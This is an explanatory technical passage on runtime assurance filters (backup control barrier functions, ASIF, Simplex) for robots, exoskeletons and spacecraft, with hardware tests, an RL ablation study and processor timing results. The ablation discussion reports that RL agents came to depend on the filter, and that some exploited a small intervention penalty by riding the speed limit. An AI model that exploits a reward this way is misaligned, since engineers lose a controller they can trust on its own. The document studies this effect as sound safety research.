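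Uzun and Daş (2026), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion*, enlarge the certified region while the machine is running. Their filter stores chains of small balls along simulated backup paths. The backup controller carries each ball into the next, and the last ball of a chain lies in the backup set or in an older ball. A later simulation can stop as soon as it reaches any stored ball, because the path from there is already certified. With T = 1, the vehicle's first certified region covers speeds up to 1. Storing balls there would let the filter certify speeds approaching 2 without a longer simulation. Uzun and Daş prove that safety holds as the collection grows. In simulation, a quadrotor completed its task safely with a shorter horizon than the standard method used.

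### When the machine cannot stay in the backup set

Sometimes no convenient backup set is invariant, or the machine only has to reach a place where it can end its task. For example, rules for transoceanic flights require an aircraft to stay within a specified flying time of an airfield, but this requirement doesn't cover what happens after landing.

For such cases, Gurriet replaces the endpoint constraint with one on the time to safety, which is how long the backup controller needs to reach the backup set. While the backup controller runs, this time falls by one second every second. The filter allows it to rise, but limits the rise more tightly as it nears the horizon T. A further constraint excludes paths that only graze the edge of the backup set, because a tiny change in the state could make their arrival time jump.

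The resulting guarantee is weaker. The machine stays safe and within time T of the backup set, but the guarantee ends if it enters that set. Gurriet illustrated this with a simulated pendulum that could rest safely against a hard stop on one side but must not fall past a limit on the other. The filter slowed the pendulum to a halt before the limit but let it fall against the stop.

### A cheaper filter without the QP

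Computing the sensitivity matrix takes a lot of computation for machines with many state variables. With n state variables, the filter has to integrate n + n² numbers, which is 6 for the vehicle (n = 2) and 156 for a machine with n = 12.

Gurriet also describes a version that takes less computation. It blends the desired command with the backup command, giving the backup more weight as the simulated path gets closer to breaking a rule, and full control at the edge of the safe set. This needs only the simulation. The blend is more conservative than the QP because it always uses the backup command at the edge, where the QP could return any safe command. In the pendulum simulations, the blend also tended to oscillate near the edge, and Gurriet reduced the oscillation with a damping term.

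### Tests on robots

The most direct hardware test of the full method used the Segway again, this time balancing on two wheels. It had to stay within 1 metre of its starting point and within 30 degrees of upright. The backup was a standard balancing controller, which the filter simulated one second ahead in steps of 0.01 seconds. The filter ran 800 times a second on the Segway's own computer. The primary controller received a series of target positions outside the permitted range. The Segway left the range and eventually fell over when the filter was off, but stayed upright and within the range when it was on. The test covered a single scenario on a machine with four state variables, but it showed that the calculation can keep up with a fast control loop.

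The industrial arm was a harder problem, with six joints and a person walking nearby. Its model had thirteen state variables, including time. For each future moment, the allowable set excluded everywhere the person could have reached by then at a given top speed. The backup manoeuvre folded the arm into a closed-off column around its base. Each new measurement of the person's position shrank the excluded region, and the filter could use the update immediately, whereas an explicit filter would have needed a new safe set each time.

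In simulation, the filter ran 200 times a second on a desktop computer and kept the arm just clear of the person. One evaluation of the arm's dynamics took 4 microseconds, while their derivatives under the backup controller took 42, so the sensitivity calculation took up most of the computing time. The guarantee holds only if the person never exceeds the assumed speed or enters the column. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) likewise checks the backup path against where obstacles will be at each future moment, using predictions from vision.

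The other two demonstrations used the blended filter. In one, a simulated quadrotor explored a cave measuring 240 by 460 metres in just under 28 minutes. Its backup manoeuvre was to stop and steer away from nearby obstacles. The planner commanded an average speed of 4.09 metres per second, and the quadrotor averaged 3.28, about 20% slower. It never came closer to an obstacle than the minimum distance of 0.2 metres.

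The theory did not fully cover cases where a new laser scan revealed an obstacle that put the drone outside its updated safe set. Gurriet relied on the drone being able to stop within the space it had already seen, and reports that the filter recovered quickly in practice.

The exoskeleton test was on hardware, but it used the filter for rehabilitation rather than safety. The exoskeleton, Wandercraft's Atalante, has twelve powered joints and can walk for a person with paraplegia. Patients who are regaining strength need less help, so the filter let the wearer move the swinging leg freely within a band around a planned step and pushed back only near the edge. With the exoskeleton empty and hanging in the air, the hip angle stayed inside the band over 30 steps. The filter also kept the joints within their bands when a person walked in the exoskeleton on a treadmill, whether actively or passively.

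### Disturbances and reachable sets

The force of the wearer's push was unknown, so the exoskeleton's filter simulated the backup controller twice, once for the strongest push in each direction. This works for systems in which a stronger push always moves every later state in the same direction.

The vehicle is such a system. Suppose a gust can add or remove up to 0.2 units of acceleration. From (−1, 1), full braking would leave 0.5 units in still air but only 0.375 with the gust behind the vehicle. The possible positions spread over 0.2 units after one unit of time and 0.8 after two, so a long horizon becomes a disadvantage when disturbances are large.

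Abate and Coogan (2020), in *Enforcing Safety at Runtime for Systems with Disturbances*, extend the idea to systems with more complicated responses. They simulate a model with twice as many state variables, which tracks the lower and upper corners of a box containing every state that the disturbances could produce. If the whole box lies in the backup set at some moment within the horizon, the backup controller is safe from the current state. This relies on a check, made in advance, that no unsafe state lies within the horizon of the backup set.

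The filter takes the lowest value of the backup set's function over the corners of the box. This minimum has kinks, so Abate and Coogan replace it with a smooth approximation that is always slightly below the true minimum. Because of this gap, even the backup command may fail the constraint near the edge. If the QP has no solution, the filter applies the backup command, which was already shown to be safe using the box.

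They tested this on a simulated platoon of three vehicles with limits on the distances between them. The platoon left the backup set but stayed where the backup controller could return it to that set. Each optimisation took 0.54 seconds on average, against a time step of 0.01 seconds, so this implementation was 54 times too slow to run in real time. It used a general-purpose modelling tool in MATLAB, and dedicated code could be much faster.

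*Verification and Runtime Assurance for Dynamical Systems with Uncertainty* (Abate, Mote and colleagues, 2021) removes the online simulation. Its filter needs only one constraint per face of the safe set, however many disturbances there are, and it also handles uncertain measurements, but the designer must again provide an explicit safe set.

Recent work on backup CBFs still simulates the backup manoeuvre but treats the uncertainty more precisely. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) puts a running estimate of the machine's unknown parameters into the barrier constraints. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) addresses errors in the estimated state when the actuators have limits.

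## Use with reinforcement learning and in spacecraft

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, usually a neural network that turns the state into a command, by having it act many times and scoring each result with a number called the reward. The training algorithm adjusts the network to increase its total reward. Engineers can rarely verify the resulting network, so it is a natural primary controller to pair with an ASIF.

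### Filtering after training or during it

It is simplest to train the policy in simulation without a filter and add the filter at deployment. Filtering during training as well keeps the machine safe during exploration, which matters most when training on real hardware. However, this changes what the policy learns, because the machine may not carry out the policy's commands exactly.

When the vehicle is one unit from the wall at speed 1, with α(s) = 2s, and the policy commands full throttle, the filter sends u = 0 and the vehicle coasts. If the training algorithm records the policy's command, its data pair full throttle with a harmless coast, so training does not discourage the policy from commanding full throttle there. If the algorithm records the corrected command, the data match what the vehicle did but omit the policy's original command. The designer can also record the original command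 and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes, so that the policy learns to avoid commands that need correction.

### The 2022 ablation study

An ablation study removes or swaps parts of a system to find out what each contributes. For *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents in simulation. One task was to keep a pendulum within one radian of upright. The other was to dock a spacecraft, in a two-dimensional and a three-dimensional version. The spacecraft started at rest 100 to 150 metres from its target and had to come within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 metres per second. The main safety rule was a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft approached, from about 0.41 metres per second at 100 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres.

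The docking tasks compared explicit and implicit versions of both Simplex and ASIF, while the pendulum used only implicit Simplex. The team used two training algorithms. PPO learns only from commands produced by its current policy, whereas SAC reuses older experience and encourages varied commands. For each of 88 combinations of task, filter, algorithm and training arrangement, the team trained ten agents from different random seeds and tested each agent 100 times, both with and without the filter.

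The table gives their results for PPO on two-dimensional docking with the explicit filters. "On" is the share of test runs that ended in docking with the filter, and "off" is the share without it. "Violations" is the average number of time steps per run on which the agent broke a safety rule with the filter off.

| Training arrangement | ASIF: on | ASIF: off | ASIF: violations | Simplex: on | Simplex: off | Simplex: violations |
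|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 61% | 37% | 126 | 60% | 47% | 132 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 68% | 69% | 1 | 67% | 68% | 1 |
| Filter, no penalty | 96% | 23% | 127 | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 93% | 80% | 153 | 88% | 89% | 1 |
| Filter, corrected command recorded | 0% | 0% | 21 | 0% | 0% | 18 |

Agents trained with ASIF and no penalty came to depend on the filter. They docked in 96% of runs with it and 23% without it. Adding the penalty during training raised the docking rate without the filter to 80%, but these agents still broke the speed limit on about 150 steps per run when the filter was off. Agents trained with explicit Simplex and a penalty behaved almost identically with and without their filter.

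Hamilton and colleagues attribute the difference to Simplex intervening later than ASIF, which lets the agent explore more of the states near the limit.

The size of the penalties may also have contributed. An unfiltered agent lost at least 0.1 in reward for each step over the speed limit, while a filtered agent lost 0.001 for each intervention. In the tests, the ASIF agents trained with a penalty needed about 200 interventions per run, for which the penalties would total about 0.2, compared with a reward of 1 for docking. These agents could therefore fly at the speed limit and let the filter hold the spacecraft there for only a small penalty. Consistent with this, their runs with the filter on averaged only about 510 steps, compared with about 710 for agents trained with explicit Simplex and the same penalty. The team left the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

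Dependence on the filter was not unique to ASIF, and it did not always appear. In the two-dimensional task, the success rate of agents trained with implicit Simplex and a penalty fell from 73% to 46% when the filter was off. In the three-dimensional task, agents trained with explicit ASIF and a penalty docked in 89% of runs with or without the filter, but committed about six violations per run without it. Even with the same training setup, only some random seeds produced dependent agents.

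The team concluded that training without a filter but with a penalty for violations was most reliable, and that training with both a filter and a penalty was best where training itself must be safe. They ranked explicit Simplex first among the filters, but the evidence for this ranking is weaker than the evidence that agents come to depend on a filter. Agents trained with a penalty and no filter were, as described, trained the same way in all four filter comparisons, but their unfiltered docking rate in two dimensions ranged from 68% to 93%. A gap of that size between two filters could therefore be chance.

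Implicit ASIF failed completely in three dimensions, and the filter seems to be at fault. Agents trained without it docked in 80% of runs when it was off and in 3% when it was on. It changed their command at every step, and a filter set up that way would prevent any policy from working.

Recording the corrected command worked badly with PPO, whose update assumes that the recorded command came from the current policy and was not changed afterward. In the explicit ASIF runs, the average correction was nearly ten times the largest thrust available on one axis, so the policy's own output had drifted far outside the permitted range. On the pendulum, agents trained this way balanced for all 200 steps with the filter and for about 65 without it.

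The study provides less evidence about SAC. SAC agents balanced the pendulum well under every arrangement but rarely docked under any, partly because the docking rewards were designed with PPO in mind.

### A 2026 test of a different shield

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent ablation. Its policy chooses both a command and how long to hold it, because fewer updates mean less communication. Its filter, called a shield, predicts the state at the end of the chosen interval. If that state would break a limit, the shield, unlike an ASIF, switches to a fixed feedback law and the shortest interval, much as Simplex would.

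They disabled the shield and its penalty together and trained again, with three seeds per task. The policy's average interval fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 on a cart balancing a pole, and from 0.281 to 0.222 on a quadrotor moving in a plane. Training with the shield and penalty therefore improved performance here, although the experiment cannot separate their effects.

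These agents showed little sign of depending on the shield. The SAC policies never triggered it in the standard tests, so switching it off would not have changed those results. Each intervention in this study carried a penalty of 100, while a perfect step earned a reward of at most 18. This is consistent with the idea that a heavy penalty prevents dependence, but the tasks and filters also differed from those used in 2022.

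Hamilton and colleagues found that PPO gained more than SAC from training with a filter. In the 2026 experiments, however, PPO failed to learn long intervals on the pendulum, while SAC and another method that reuses old experience succeeded. The best algorithm probably depends more on the task and the reward than on whether a filter is used.

A policy's dependence on the filter matters even if the filter will always be on. Hobbs and colleagues intend RTA to add to the confidence engineers already have in the primary controller, not to replace it. If the policy is unsafe without the filter, a fault in the filter leaves the machine with no protection.

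### Safety rules for docking and inspection

Much of the spacecraft work on ASIF concerns one vehicle, the deputy, moving close to another, the chief, to dock with or inspect it. Over short distances, their relative motion follows linear equations, and thrusters push the deputy along each axis. The deputy in these studies has a mass of 12 kg and a maximum thrust of 1 newton per axis, so it can accelerate at up to about 0.08 metres per second squared along each axis.

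The rule against collision is the vehicle's braking curve in three dimensions:

h(x) = √(2a(d − r)) − s ≥ 0.

Here d is the distance between the two spacecraft, r is the distance at which they would touch, a is the acceleration available for braking, and s is the speed at which the deputy is closing in. The square root is the highest closing speed from which the deputy can still stop before the two touch.

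With a = 0.078 metres per second squared and r = 10 metres, the collision rule would allow an approach at almost 4 metres per second from 110 metres away. A second, much stricter rule limits the speed to 0.2 metres per second plus about 0.002 for each metre of distance, which gives 0.43 at 110 metres. When the deputy flies straight at the chief, the collision rule is stricter only in the last 30 centimetres or so. Designers add the speed rule to leave time for dealing with faults.

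Each rule needs its Lie derivatives, which are tedious to work out by hand and easy to get wrong. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs, 2022) presents software that computes them automatically. The user writes the rules, the model of the machine and a strengthening function for each rule in Python, with a backup controller if the filter needs one. The JAX library then computes exact derivatives at the current state by applying the chain rule to each operation in that code. The software can build explicit or implicit versions of both Simplex and ASIF.

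One simulation had five deputy spacecraft around a chief spacecraft. Each deputy had its own explicit ASIF with ten constraints. Four kept it away from the other deputies, one kept it away from the chief, one set the distance-dependent speed limit, one kept its sensors from pointing at the Sun, and three capped its speed, one for each axis. The primary controllers were designed to fly aggressively, and the filters kept every constraint satisfied for 2,000 simulated seconds. A run took 1.43 seconds on a laptop processor, or about 0.14 milliseconds per filter update.

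### Conflicting rules when a spacecraft turns

The safety rules for turning a spacecraft can require conflicting orientations. McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering*, simulated a small satellite that turns by speeding up or slowing down internal wheels. A sensor on one face had to stay at least 40 degrees away from the Sun, an antenna on another had to face the Earth, and solar panels on a third had to keep the battery above a minimum charge. One side had to stay below 10 °C, and both the satellite's rotation and its wheels had speed limits.

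The antenna rule conflicted with the others most often, so the team added a slack variable that lets the QP break that rule at a penalty. The penalty is so large that the QP breaks the rule only when no command satisfies all the rules. This weakens the safety guarantee more than Gurriet's relaxation of α, which leaves the safety condition at the edge of the set intact. The slack is reasonable for the antenna rule because satellites communicate with ground stations only at scheduled times. When the team moved the slack to the Sun rule in one example, the filter let the sensor point too close to the Sun.

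They then ran 5,000 simulations of 2,000 seconds each, starting from random states that satisfied every rule with some margin. The primary controller gave no commands, and there was no sensor noise or disturbance. Not counting the antenna rule, the satellite broke no rules in 98.32% of the runs. In the other 84, it most often broke the Sun rule, followed by the speed limit on one of the wheels.

A filter with a valid safe set and fast enough updates should not fail under these conditions. The failures mean that the combined rules did not define a control-invariant set, or that one-second updates were too slow. When the QP had no solution, the simulation also passed on the unfiltered command, which would be the wrong response on a real spacecraft.

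### Computing time on space processors

Processors for spacecraft lag behind ordinary ones because they have to withstand radiation. In *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) timed filters for an inspection task with six constraints on three commercial NVIDIA boards and one radiation-tolerant processor, the Unibap iX10. They did not test the radiation-hardened processors that long missions use.

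They also timed a discrete version alongside the explicit and implicit filters. It predicts the state at the next update and limits how far h can fall by then. This suits a filter that updates infrequently, but the constraint is usually no longer linear in the command, so the filter needs a general nonlinear solver instead of a QP solver.

The table shows times in milliseconds on one commercial board and on the iX10, measured with random desired commands and states inside the safe set. "Typical" is the average of the middle half of the measurements. The implicit filter predicted 20 seconds ahead.

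| Filter | AGX Orin: typical | AGX Orin: longest | iX10: typical | iX10: longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 2.8 | 13 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Implicit, 2 simulated points | 6.1 | 19 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Implicit, 20 simulated points | 12.6 | 28 | 5.6 | 8.7 |
| Discrete, 1-second step | 16.5 | 48 | 4.2 | 17,362 |

The two processors are not directly comparable, because the team ran Python on the commercial boards and C++ on the iX10. The neural network used as the primary controller took about 0.025 milliseconds on the iX10, so the filter accounts for most of the computing time.

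The team estimated that the inspection task needs at most ten updates a second, which allows 100 milliseconds for each. They concluded that every filter except the discrete one meets this limit. On the iX10, those filters ran well within it. On the commercial boards, some exceeded it for states that may have been outside the safe set, including times of 148 milliseconds for an explicit filter and 543 for an implicit one. The discrete filter was much slower on the iX10, where some runs reached the 60-second cut-off.

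### Quadrotors standing in for spacecraft

The results earlier in this section come from simulation or from timing the software. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) used laboratory hardware. Quadrotors in a caged room flew scaled-down versions of spacecraft trajectories while cameras tracked their positions. In the main tests, one metre in the room represented 65 metres in space, and events ran ten times faster.

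The team used no safety rules when training neural networks to inspect a spacecraft, called the chief, and added an explicit ASIF with six constraints only after training. With the filter on, one network circled the chief more closely and used less fuel, because the filter often held it to the speed limits, but the network failed to inspect every point on the chief. A network trained under those speed limits might have planned a better route.

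In the collision test, a simple feedback controller steered the deputy straight at the chief, and the filter had to keep them 10 metres apart. When the filter used the deputy's simulated position, the simulated deputy stopped at the boundary. The quadrotor following it crossed the boundary, which the filter could not prevent because it had no information about the quadrotor. When the filter used the quadrotor's measured position instead, both the simulated deputy and the quadrotor crossed the boundary. They then stayed close to it and did not continue towards the chief, as expected from the barrier constraint's behaviour outside the safe set.

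The filter made no allowance for sensor error, so a small violation was to be expected from the theory in the earlier sections. Dunlap and colleagues therefore recommend a robust version. The demonstration tested the filter with noisy measurements and imperfect tracking on a real vehicle, but not with thrusters or in orbital conditions. A separate safety filter had to keep the quadrotors off the laboratory walls.

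### Certifying an optimiser

Certification is the process of checking whether a system meets the standards for its class. ASIFs have been eligible since the 2021 revision of ASTM F3269, the standard for RTA on unmanned aircraft, but their designers still have to show that they work. The flight record of Auto GCAS is of limited help because that system switches to a fixed manoeuvre and doesn't solve an optimisation problem.

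The objection to ASIF is that an optimiser is harder to verify than a switch. The optimiser repeats its calculation until the answer is good enough, so its running time can vary with the input, and sometimes it finds no answer. The 60-second runs on the iX10 are an extreme case. Even for the faster filters, the longest observed time does not establish an upper limit, because an untested state may take longer.

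Those extreme runs came from a nonlinear solver, which partly answers the objection. A QP is much easier to solve, and for small ones engineers can compute the solutions in advance or use direct algebra, which puts a firm limit on the running time.

Engineers do not have to trust the solver, because checking its answer is far simpler than finding it. For the vehicle at (−1, 1) with α(s) = 2s, the barrier constraint reduces to −2u ≥ 0. If the solver returns u = 0, the command passes. If a bug makes it return u = 0.3, or it returns nothing before the deadline, a switch applies full braking. The solver can then remain unverified, like the primary controller, while engineers verify the short checking calculation, the switch and the backup manoeuvre.

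This arrangement needs a backup controller, so it loses an advantage of explicit ASIF, which otherwise works without one. The backup must satisfy all the safety rules at once, starting from any state in which the switch might use it. For the turning satellite, a single manoeuvre must protect the sensor, the battery and the wheels. The check uses the same model and function h as the solver, so it would not detect a mistake in the model or in h.
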